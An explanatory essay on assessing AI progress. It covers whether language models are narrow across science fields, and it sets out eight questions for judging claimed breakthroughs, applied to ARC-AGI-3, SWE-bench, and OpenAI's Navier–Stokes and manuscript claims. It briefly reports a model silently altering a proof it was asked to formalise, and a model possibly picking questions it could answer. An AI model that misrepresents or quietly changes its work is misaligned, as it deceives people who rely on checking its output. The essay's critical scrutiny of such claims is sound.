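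Forecasts of AI progress can be wrong for many reasons other than a leap. At METR's original doubling time of seven months, the time horizon grows about elevenfold in two years. At the more recent doubling time of three and a half months, it grows about 116-fold. If the recent rate held, a forecaster who relied on the older one would be wrong by a factor of more than ten, even if no single model had jumped above the one before it. People who look at AI only occasionally will be surprised even if the rate never changes, because they see several years of progress at once.

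The strength of the evidence depends on how often people would be surprised anyway. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is a real leap. A real leap would surprise 90% of observers, but ordinary progress would surprise 60% of them, because most don't follow the trends. Learning that a randomly chosen observer was surprised raises the probability of a leap only from 20% to 27%:

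(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.27

For a forecaster whom ordinary progress surprises only 10% of the time, the same calculation gives 69%. Surprise is therefore much stronger evidence when it comes from people with a record of accurate forecasts on the same measure than when it comes from the field at large.

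## How much of AI a language model covers

Publication counts show how many researchers work on language models, but a small topic can still change a large field. Sceptics who call language models narrow doubt that this is happening. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. AI is a collection of subfields, each with its own problems.
2. Text generation is one of those subfields.
3. So an advance in text generation moves only a part of AI.

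In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues that the term "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She considers programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, translate, transcribe speech, match faces and generate text to be separate systems, each built for its purpose, even if some share components. Each research area also has its own community, which kept working on its problems when "AI" was out of fashion.

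In *The myth of the monolith* (Brookings Institution, 2025), Kerry and Mishra sort a public dataset of more than 20,000 AI tasks into domains and conclude that language models are "just one slice of the broader AI stack". They accept that neural networks in all these domains share basic building blocks, but deny that this means language models drive progress in vision, robotics or health care.

*AI Snake Oil* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) compares the term "AI" to the word "vehicle" in an imagined world that has no other word for bicycles, buses and spacecraft. When rockets improve there, the news reports that vehicles have become faster, and people call their dealers to ask about the new models. The roboticist Rodney Brooks repeats the comparison in *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter of the AAAI report. Language Log's *"AI" == "vehicle"?* quotes with approval his remark that almost any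 statement about "vehicles" would be true of only a small fraction of them.

The comparison with vehicles is a good warning against careless generalisation. We can't infer anything from a better chatbot about the software a bank uses to assess loans. But different vehicles also share parts, and in the early twentieth century the petrol engine changed cars, boats and aeroplanes. The argument from narrowness works only if advances in text generation mostly stay within that subfield, and the existence of separate subfields doesn't show that they do.

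### Four senses of "narrow"

In pretraining, a language model learns only to predict the next token, but doing this well takes more than grammar. A model will be better at continuing "17 × 24 =" if it can multiply, and better at continuing the record of a chess game if it can work out which moves are legal.

Language models produce only tokens, but tokens can represent things other than words. RT-2, a robot controller that Google DeepMind announced in 2023, produces tokens as a chatbot does, but they represent the movements of a robot arm as whole numbers from 0 to 255. If the arm can move up to 10 centimetres left or right in one step, dividing this 20-centimetre range into 256 parts makes each part about 0.08 centimetres wide, so 128 means "stay still" and 192 means "move 5 centimetres to the right".

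A third sense is the range of tasks a system performs, and a fourth is the share of AI research devoted to that kind of system. The share is a poor guide to the range. GPT-3 could attempt translation, arithmetic and question answering in 2020, when few AI papers were about language models. Convolutional networks, the family that includes AlexNet, dominated computer vision research in the mid-2010s, but each trained network usually performed one task. Language models are still a minority topic at general machine learning conferences today. *The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025* (Praas, Balland and colleagues, 2025) names reinforcement learning and robotics as the dominant field at NeurIPS.

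Bender makes a related distinction between a type of algorithm that researchers can train for many tasks, producing a specialist system each time, and a single system that learns as flexibly as people do. She considers pursuing the latter scientifically and socially harmful. Chatbots fall in between, since one trained model performs many tasks without necessarily learning as people do. Her claim that AI systems are all purpose-built is therefore hard to apply to chatbots. She lists translation and text generation separately, for example, but a single chatbot does both. She would reply that chatbots only manipulate the form of language and that benchmark scores don't establish real abilities. That reply disputes whether chatbots understand what they write, but a system could do a wide range of useful work without understanding.

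We can test whether text generation is separate from the rest of AI by asking what other subfields have taken from it. A subfield may take its whole method from text generation, as when engineers build a system on a trained language model, or it may take only components, such as attention, or nothing at all.

### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Researchers have tried to predict the shape from the chain since the 1970s, and since 1994 they have compared their methods every two years in a blind contest called CASP. As *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* explains, the organisers release the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have measured but not yet published. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measurements.

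Much of the progress before AlphaFold came from comparing related proteins across species. Suppose the amino acid at position 75 tends to change whenever the one at position 20 does. The two positions probably touch in the folded protein, so that a change in one requires a matching change in the other. A list of such contacts narrows down the shapes the chain can take.

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind entered in the 2020 contest, combined this kind of evidence with a new neural network. According to The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale*, accuracy rose from at most 60% in earlier systems to almost 90%. One of the most abrupt gains in AI therefore came from a system that does only one job, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that narrow systems advance gradually.

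Accuracy on single proteins then levelled off. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* reports a small improvement from 2020 to 2022 and almost none in 2024, even though AlphaFold 3 had come out. Many predictions were already as close to the measured structure as experimental error allows.

The usual score, GDT-TS, averages the shares of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). If these shares are 60%, 80%, 95% and 100%, the score is 0.84. On 12 single-chain proteins from the 2024 contest, *Boosting AlphaFold protein tertiary structure prediction through MSA engineering* gives average scores of 0.825 for AlphaFold 2 and 0.838 for AlphaFold 3. Counting the best of each program's top five predictions instead of its first choice raises the scores to 0.830 and 0.870,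 so AlphaFold 3 often produced a better structure than the one it ranked first.

A team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin, which won several categories in the 2026 contest, worked on this problem of choosing. Xinhua reports that the team ran several prediction programs in parallel and then selected among their results. The report relies on the team's account and doesn't give the size of the team's lead.

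Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction*, consider structure prediction largely solved for single proteins but find it still difficult to predict how antibodies bind to their targets. In August 2026, Randolph reported in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that researchers still struggle to predict how proteins switch between shapes as they work. Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of DeepMind, claimed in February 2026 to have more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a hard test of predicting how proteins bind small molecules.

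AlphaFold 2 uses components from research on text, including attention. Part of its training is filling in hidden amino acids, much as BERT fills in missing words. Its successors also use diffusion, a method from image generation. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) describes a class of diffusion models that jointly predict the structures of a protein and the molecule bound to it, which researchers used to treat as two problems.

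Some protein research has adopted the whole method of language modelling. Biohub (2026), a research organisation, trained a language model on about 2.8 billion protein sequences and built a structure predictor, ESMFold2, on top of it. Callaway and Naddaf (2026) report in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* that the resulting atlas contains 1.1 billion predicted structures, about four times the roughly 260 million in Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*. The atlas's size doesn't show that its predictions are more accurate, and the claim that ESMFold2 leads on standard benchmarks comes from Biohub itself. The underlying model learned from amino acids instead of English, so a better chatbot would not automatically improve it.

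### Weather forecasting

Meteorologists have simulated the atmosphere on computers since 1950. They divide it into a grid and use the laws of physics to calculate how wind, temperature and pressure in each cell will change over a few minutes, then repeat the calculation from the new state. Their forecasts have improved gradually. In 2015 Peter Bauer and colleagues estimated that forecasts for three to ten days ahead had been gaining about one day of useful range per decade.

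GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, learned from 39 years of weather records. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours from now, and uses that prediction as input for the next step. Forty steps give a ten-day forecast. It was more accurate than the main forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), then the leading physics-based forecast, on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time.

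This loop resembles the way a language model generates text, but it did not come from language models. Physical simulations had advanced in time steps for decades, and GraphCast's design came from research on using neural networks to simulate physical systems.

In February 2025, ECMWF began running its own learned model daily, and reported gains of up to 20% over physical models on some measures. The model's central calculations use a transformer, a component that came from text generation. Both this model and GraphCast still depend heavily on physical models, which helped produce their training data and help estimate the state of the atmosphere at the start of each forecast.

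### Computer vision

AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012, was a convolutional network and did not build on language models. Convolutional networks go back to Kunihiko Fukushima's work around 1980 and to Yann LeCun's programs for reading handwritten digits at the end of that decade.

In 2020, Google researchers introduced the Vision Transformer, which applies the transformer, a component from text research, to images. It cuts an image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a sequence of 14 × 14 = 196 squares. Attention then relates the squares to one another as it would relate words in a sentence.

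DINOv3, which Meta released in August 2025, is a Vision Transformer with 7 billion parameters. Its architecture came from language research, but Meta trained it on 1.7 billion images without captions or labels. Other recent systems need text as well as images. Meta's SAM 3, from November 2025, outlines every object in an image that matches a short phrase such as "yellow school bus". Meta reported that it reached 75 to 80% of human performance on the company's own test.

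Language models also use ideas from computer vision. The transformer's layers contain shortcut connections that Kaiming He and colleagues devised for image recognition in 2015. Very deep networks are hard to train without these connections.

### Robotics

Factories have used robot arms since 1961. For decades engineers planned the movements in advance and corrected them with control theory, the mathematics of steering a machine by feedback. Later, researchers trained robots by demonstration or by trial and error.

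RT-2, a model that controls robots, uses a method that comes from language models. Google DeepMind started with a model trained on images and text from the web, then trained it further on recorded robot movements. RT-2 succeeded in 62% of trials in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for its predecessor, which had learned mainly from robot data. Knowledge from the web helped RT-2 identify objects that were missing from the robot recordings.

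Robot walking depends much less on language. Engineers commonly train walking controllers by reinforcement learning in a physics simulator, which requires no text and lets a robot fall thousands of times without breaking anything.

Housework was still difficult for robots at the end of 2025. That December, the winner of the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest of 50 simulated household tasks, scored 26%, including partial credit for unfinished tasks. The winning team had built on a robot model that itself began as a model of images and text. Robotics has had another year to improve since then, so the score can't establish what robots are unable to do now.

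### Mathematical proof

Computer programs proved theorems long before language models could write a coherent paragraph. The Logic Theorist, a 1956 program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic. In 1996 a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. Other researchers developed proof assistants, which check every step of a proof written in a formal language.

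Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combined these traditions with a language model in 2024. The model proposes proof steps in the formal language of Lean, a proof assistant that rejects invalid steps. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to propose the kinds of steps that led to complete proofs. AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together scored 28 out of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students.

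In 2025, general reasoning models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points. They wrote their proofs in ordinary English, without a proof assistant. Companies have since claimed much harder results, some of which mathematicians dispute.

| Area | Main advance | Its own lineage | State in 2025 or 2026 | Debt to language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | AlphaFold 2, 2020 | Comparison of related proteins, blind contests since 1994 | Over 260 million structures in AlphaFold's database | Components; whole method in ESMFold2 |
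| Weather forecasting | GraphCast, 2023 | Physical simulation since 1950 | ECMWF's learned model up to 20% better on some measures | Nothing in GraphCast; components in ECMWF's model |
| Computer vision | AlexNet, 2012 | Convolutional networks since about 1980 | DINOv3 trained on 1.7 billion images without captions | Nothing in AlexNet; components since 2020 |
| Robotics | RT-2, 2023 | Industrial arms since 1961, control theory, simulators | 26% in a simulated household contest | Method for following instructions; little for walking |
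| Mathematical proof | AlphaProof, 2024 | Theorem provers since 1956, proof assistants | 35 of 42 points at the 2025 Olympiad | Method |

How far an advance spreads depends on what kind it is. The transformer was a new component, and researchers in all five areas now use it. A larger or better-trained chatbot helps most directly where engineers build on such models, as in mathematical proof and robots that follow instructions, but it would not change GraphCast's weather forecasts.

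### One model for work once divided among subfields

A single trained model now does work that used to require a different system in each subfield. This is the best argument against treating the subfields as separate, since they could borrow from each other and still remain separate. The same chatbot can translate a letter, transcribe a recording, describe a photograph, write a program and prove a theorem. In the annual translation contest of 2024, the general model Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished in the top group for nine of the eleven language pairs, ahead of many systems built for translation.

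Kerry and Mishra report that generative AI is rapidly taking over functions from specialised systems. For example, a customer-service chatbot may now classify a request, find the relevant document and adapt its answer to the customer, tasks that once took separate models. AI can therefore be plural, as they claim, even as one kind of model does a growing share of the work.

Research organisations are changing too. In summer 2026 Google DeepMind confirmed that it had moved most of AlphaFold's original authors to other projects. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, the company had organised its science around single problems for nine years. It is now also building systems on Gemini, its general language model, to assist scientists and eventually automate parts of their work. This suggests that the company expects progress to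 come from general models, but it isn't evidence that Gemini predicts protein structures better than AlphaFold. Some of the researchers also moved to specialised work on enzymes, nuclear fusion and genomics.

It is an open question whether general models can take over protein prediction. Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Dream-Folding-Bench* that a series of reports within one week described general-purpose agents doing tasks from interpreting protein sequences to designing proteins. They consider it unclear how reliably such agents can predict structures, and created a benchmark to test this.

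### Dependence on tools and hardware

Defenders of the narrowness argument reply that general systems often rely on other people's advances. An agent that answers a question about a protein may have run AlphaFold, and an agent that proves a theorem may have used Lean to find its mistakes. Kerry and Mishra describe generative AI as a front end, with specialised systems behind it supplying the intelligence. Robots also need motors, sensors and batteries, which training on more text cannot replace.

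This reply is stronger for some tasks than for others. The 2025 Olympiad models worked without a proof assistant, so that tool can't explain their scores. For proteins, one could compare the specialised program's score alone with its score when an agent runs it. If AlphaFold scores 0.84 both ways, the agent has made the program easier to use but no more accurate. If the agent raises the score to 0.90 by choosing better among candidates, some of the accuracy comes from the agent.

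A language model that needs tools may still have broad knowledge, just as a biologist may who can't determine a structure without an X-ray machine. But this dependence does show that better language models may not be enough to speed up a whole field.

In *Implications for AI Research*, Senator (2026) finds a precedent in the expert systems of the 1980s, which applied hand-written rules to specialist problems. Programs for medical diagnosis did little for doctors' overall productivity, because diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's job. Rule-based processing survived mainly as a feature of databases and other larger systems. Senator expects that AI technologies will often be most useful as components, though he does not rule out language models transforming the world as the internet did.

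Suppose a drug project spends 20% of its time designing molecules on a computer and 80% testing them in a laboratory. If AI makes the design work ten times as fast, the project still takes 0.02 + 0.80 = 82% of the original time. But if the designs are also good enough to halve the testing time, it takes only 0.02 + 0.40 = 42%. In an early result of this kind, Biohub reports that its researchers used ESMFold2 to design proteins that bind to five targets in cancer and immunology. The computer search took days, and laboratory tests confirmed that some of the designs bound strongly.

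## How to judge a claimed breakthrough

Biohub itself announced that its protein designs had bound to cancer targets. Most striking results in AI reach the public this way, from the organisation that built the system and often before anyone else has examined it. Readers who can't repeat the work can still ask eight questions about it:

1. What exactly is the claim, and on which measure?
2. Who has checked it?
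3. What did the earlier trend predict?
4. What else changed, such as the compute, the number of attempts, the tools or the harness?
5. Did anyone tune the older systems equally well?
6. Is the test sound, and was it new to the system?
7. What had people already done?
8. Does the gain carry over to other tasks?

Asking the questions in this order saves effort. If a claim turns out to be false or trivial at the second question, nobody needs to work out how much of the claimed gain came from extra compute.

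### What the claim covers and who checked it

An accurate announcement can describe a much smaller result than the headlines suggest. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The theory is the subject of one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. To solve it, someone must prove both that the theory is mathematically sound without simplifying it and that it predicts no massless particles. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that OpenAI's proof deals only with the first part. A report that AI had solved the Yang–Mills problem would therefore be wrong even if the proof is correct.

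Sometimes one expert can settle within a day whether a claimed breakthrough is real. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing these problems, objected at once. His site calls a problem "open" if he personally doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom had missed, which is useful research assistance but not a mathematical discovery. The OpenAI researchers could have avoided the mistake by asking Bloom first. They admitted it and deleted most of their posts.

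### Trends, harnesses and attempts

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% on 3 September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

Whether Astra was ahead of the trend depends on which curve is fitted to the first two scores, and two scores are too few to tell which curve is right. A straight line predicts about 40% for early September, which would put Astra more than 20 points ahead. An S-shaped curve, which benchmark scores usually follow, predicts about 66%, which would put Astra slightly behind.

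The foundation also published a second score for Astra on the same day, 99.9%, using a different harness. The first score, 62.7%, came from a standard harness that favours no company's models. The second came from one with features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context, the text it can take in at one time. The harness therefore accounts for 37 points. Someone who compares 99.9% with the 0.50% score from March credits those points to the model, which is why the foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure. The higher score is still more useful to a customer who plans to run Astra with OpenAI's software.

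The number of attempts can matter as much as the harness. A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. This helps only if the successful attempt can be identified, which software can often do in mathematics and programming.

### Older systems and faulty tests

A new design often looks better than an old one because its inventors spent months finding good settings for it but took the old one's score from an earlier paper. In 2016 researchers reported that recurrent highway networks reached a perplexity of 65.4 on the Penn Treebank. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) used a program to search for the best settings for several designs, including the LSTM, which was then twenty years old. A well-tuned LSTM of about the same size did better, reaching 58.3, so the newer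 design's apparent advantage had come from tuning.

Benchmarks can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified uses tests to check models' solutions to 500 real programming problems. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. The tests rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the benchmark. If those tests rejected every correct solution except the original programmer's, a perfect programmer who had never seen them would score about 84%. A higher score would then suggest that a model remembered the expected answer. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured programming ability.

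Progress on a faulty benchmark can still be real. When Epoch AI released the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In June 2026 Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the whole benchmark's problems, and the top tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. GPT-6 Astra then scored 97.6% on the new set, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The two scores aren't exactly comparable because the problem sets differ. But even if 42% of the old top tier had been impossible to answer correctly, removing those problems would have raised the first score only to about 9%, so the corrections can't explain most of the gain.

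### Earlier work and other tasks

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, as The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If the group only found the system first, the discovery is less novel, but Claude could still have shown scientific ability by finding it independently. If Claude's contribution drew on the group's findings, the result is much weaker evidence of that ability. Telling which happened requires records of what information the model had, which outsiders rarely see.

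A gain on one test may also fail to carry over to others. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures but not on a fourth, WeirdML. The ARC Prize Foundation said it was not calling Astra an artificial general intelligence, although the model had almost completed one of the foundation's tests. Judging how far a gain extends requires results on tasks that the developer did not choose.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

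The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether the speed of a smooth three-dimensional flow can grow without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an unreleased model had proved that it can.

The official problem has four versions, and solving any one is enough. Versions A and B say that smooth flows stay smooth, while C and D say that some break down. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D. In its proof, the fluid starts at rest, a smooth external force acts on it, and a vortex forms that spirals inwards, shrinks and speeds up. This meets the official wording, but it doesn't show that a fluid can break down without an external force, which would be a stronger result. The proof is about the equations, not real water, which can't move infinitely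 fast, and it doesn't improve weather forecasts.

OpenAI released the proof in two forms, a paper of 166 pages and a version in Lean. Lean confirmed the second, but Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that it does not match the first. They illustrate the problem with the statement that

*x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 ≥ 0 whenever *x* ≥ −1

The statement is true because the left side equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and neither factor is negative in that range. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that used (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead, which gives −1 at *x* = 0 when the correct value is 1. They asked Astra to write this argument in Lean, but it corrected the factors without being asked, and Lean accepted the result. Lean had therefore verified a different proof from the one someone wanted to check, which was still wrong.

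Something similar happened with Navier–Stokes. One step in the paper limits how rapidly a certain function can vary, using information about four more derivatives of another function than the result concerns. The matching step in Lean uses five. This stronger assumption makes the Lean result weaker, so it doesn't confirm the step in the paper. Elsewhere the two versions prove different bounds by different arguments. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. They prove that no program can reliably translate all mathematical writing faithfully, though people can still check a particular translation.

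The main result is probably correct. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs. Mathematicians quoted in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) also believed the proof was technically correct, but they had learned very little from it because the paper is so hard to read.

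The result could not be placed on a trend because a Millennium problem has no partial score. The closest thing to a baseline is the First Proof challenge of February 2026, for which an OpenAI model attempted ten research problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) warned that correctness was hard to establish without experts. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, the company judged at least five attempts likely to be correct, and experts found a mistake in one it had been confident about. In August, the blogger Willison (2026) noted OpenAI's claim to have solved or advanced ten problems that had seen no progress for a decade, for less than $2,000 each. A forecaster would have expected harder problems to follow, but perhaps not one this famous within weeks.

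The mathematician Martin Hairer told NPR that everyone in the field had expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem solved. But The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes Noam Brown as telling reporters that when OpenAI set its model to work on all six remaining problems, the company's own researchers did not expect it to solve any.

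Several other things had changed along with the model. OpenAI used up to 10,000 agents at a time for about 88 hours. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, roughly as much text as a million novels. This cost millions of dollars, at least several hundred times as much as each of the August results. People also steered the effort by moving agents from other problems to this one, giving them an earlier solution to a related problem, and passing useful ideas between groups of agents. During the work, they also replaced the model with a version that had trained for longer.

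OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe giving an older model the same help. With 10,000 agents, 88 hours and the same hints, GPT-6 Astra might have failed, or it might have found the proof a few days later. Nobody outside the company can therefore say how much of the result came from the better model and how much from the money. The related problem, about the Euler equations, gives a partial answer. These equations leave out viscosity, a fluid's resistance to flow. Not every striking result required great expense, since nearly 100 agents solved a version of this problem in about 50 hours, or about 5,000 agent-hours, compared with at most 880,000 for Navier–Stokes.

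Unlike a benchmark, an unsolved problem has no published answer that the model could have memorised, but the model may still have learned from unpublished work. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, using both Claude and OpenAI's Codex. They had found a breakdown in the Euler equations with an external force. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* describes this result as a stepping stone to Navier–Stokes. OpenAI began its own effort after hearing rumours about the pair's work. Even a rumour is useful, because it suggests that present methods are good enough.

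Buckmaster says he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on his Codex sessions and got no answer. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It thinks it unlikely that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products improved its models, but accepts that it can't rule this out. It also points out that its Euler result involves no external force, so the two teams proved different things. That difference is evidence against simple copying, but it doesn't rule out a more indirect influence, and only OpenAI has the records needed to do so.

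### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the same unnamed model, with results grouped into 372 families and ranging over algebra, geometry, number theory and computer science. The Navier–Stokes proof leaves open whether the gain carries over to other problems and whether it depends on enormous amounts of compute, and the manuscripts bear on both questions. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the average result took about as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and that most results came from one fixed procedure. If that is accurate, the model's ability extends across much of mathematics and doesn't require thousands of agents. But the evidence comes from OpenAI. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math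 problems*, advises treating claims that a single agent solved a problem at the first attempt as unverified until others can run the model.

News reports disagreed about whether an advisory group of mathematicians had confirmed the results in the manuscripts. Engadget wrote that it had. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had consulted the group about how to publish the manuscripts, and the group had not endorsed the findings.

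Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three, leaving 719, and revised another fourteen, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. The seventeen withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the original 722. The true error rate could be much higher, because experts can't read hundreds of specialised papers in a few days.

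By late November, about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable but is worried about the rest of the proofs. If the 42% applies evenly to the 372 families, about 216 of them have only written arguments. At an error rate of 5%, about 11 of those would be wrong.

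The number of successes also means little without the number of failures. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. If each problem took three hours, the whole effort took 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for every published family. That may still be fast, but it is ten times the figure in the headlines. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Without them, nobody can tell whether the model succeeds on a random sample of open problems or mainly on certain kinds.

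Some mathematicians suspect that the model invented a number of the questions itself, because they are so specialised that nobody at OpenAI would have thought of them. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked. A model that chooses its own questions can choose ones it can answer, so its success rate would be weaker evidence of its ability to solve problems that other people care about. Finding good questions is a valuable research skill, but it is different from answering them.

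Lean can't detect the mistake OpenAI made with the Erdős problems, because a proof can pass every check and still repeat a result published decades ago. A proof that passes can also settle a question of no interest. Readers of the manuscripts disagree about their quality. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that those he looked at cited earlier work better than before.

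Two more claims followed on 20 November. Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a proof that a fluid can break down without any external force, and Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out that Lean checks only whether the code proves the statement at the top of the file, and that someone still has to confirm that this statement is the real problem. For the Riemann hypothesis, two organisations that maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics did so within a day, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In December 2026 the main claims stood as follows:

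| Claim | Check by software | Check by people |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an external force, OpenAI | Lean accepts the code, which differs from the paper | Several experts believe the result; few follow the paper |
| 719 remaining manuscripts, OpenAI | Lean proofs for about 42% of main results | Three withdrawals, fourteen revisions, review continuing |
| First part of Yang–Mills, OpenAI | Lean accepts about a million lines | Five physicists, chosen by OpenAI, satisfied that the code fits the problem |
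| Navier–Stokes without an external force, Alpöge and Buckmaster | Incomplete, since a numerical certificate is still unpublished | No outside check reported |
| Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge with Claude | Several programs accept about 17 million lines | Outside experts confirm the statement; nobody fully understands the proof |

The Clay Mathematics Institute takes longer to recognize a proof. Dagens PS's *AI-beviset för Riemannhypotesen håller* explains that, to win a prize, a solution must appear in a qualifying journal, withstand at least two years of scrutiny and gain wide acceptance. None of these proofs could earn a prize before late 2028, and OpenAI says it does not intend to claim one for Navier–Stokes.

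It is unclear how far the gain extends beyond mathematics. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* considers it possible that models will solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Proofs suit current training methods because a computer can check them, while a wedding planner gets feedback only once, and late in the process.

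### Believing too much and too little

People who accept an inflated claim usually skip one of the first few questions. Weil did not ask whether anyone had already solved the Erdős problems. A headline that puts 99.9% beside 0.50% leaves out the harness, and one that announces 722 breakthroughs presents manuscripts as checked results.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a real advance because each part of it had a precedent. OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory could easily be dismissed this way, since its proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that ten Balabans could have completed the work by the 1990s, but nobody completed Balaban's programme for some forty years. The precedent makes the proof less original but no less valid, and Witten himself calls it a very important milestone.

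The case against the Navier–Stokes result is similar. Researchers expected this problem to be solved next, a rival team was close, OpenAI spent millions of dollars, and the force makes the problem easier. These points affect how much credit the model deserves, but they don't change the fact that in February, OpenAI's best model had failed to give convincing proofs for several of ten much less famous problems.

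Past embarrassments are also a poor guide. In May 2026, seven months after the Erdős episode might have suggested that language models only search the literature, OpenAI announced that a model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Understanding AI counts this as the first somewhat famous problem solved by a language model. Skilled forecasters interviewed by the Forecasting Research Institute then gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, and the Riemann proof passed its checks in November. An event with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so this is only weak evidence that the forecasters underestimated the chance, but it is a reason not to treat scepticism as the safe choice.

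Dismissing a breakthrough takes evidence, just as claiming one does. Melis and colleagues gave an older design the same tuning as recurrent highway networks and found that the newer design no longer had an advantage, rather than just pointing out that it had forerunners. The equivalent test for ARC-AGI-3 is to remove OpenAI's special harness. Astra's score then drops from 99.9% to 62.7%, which is still far above March's best score of 0.50%.
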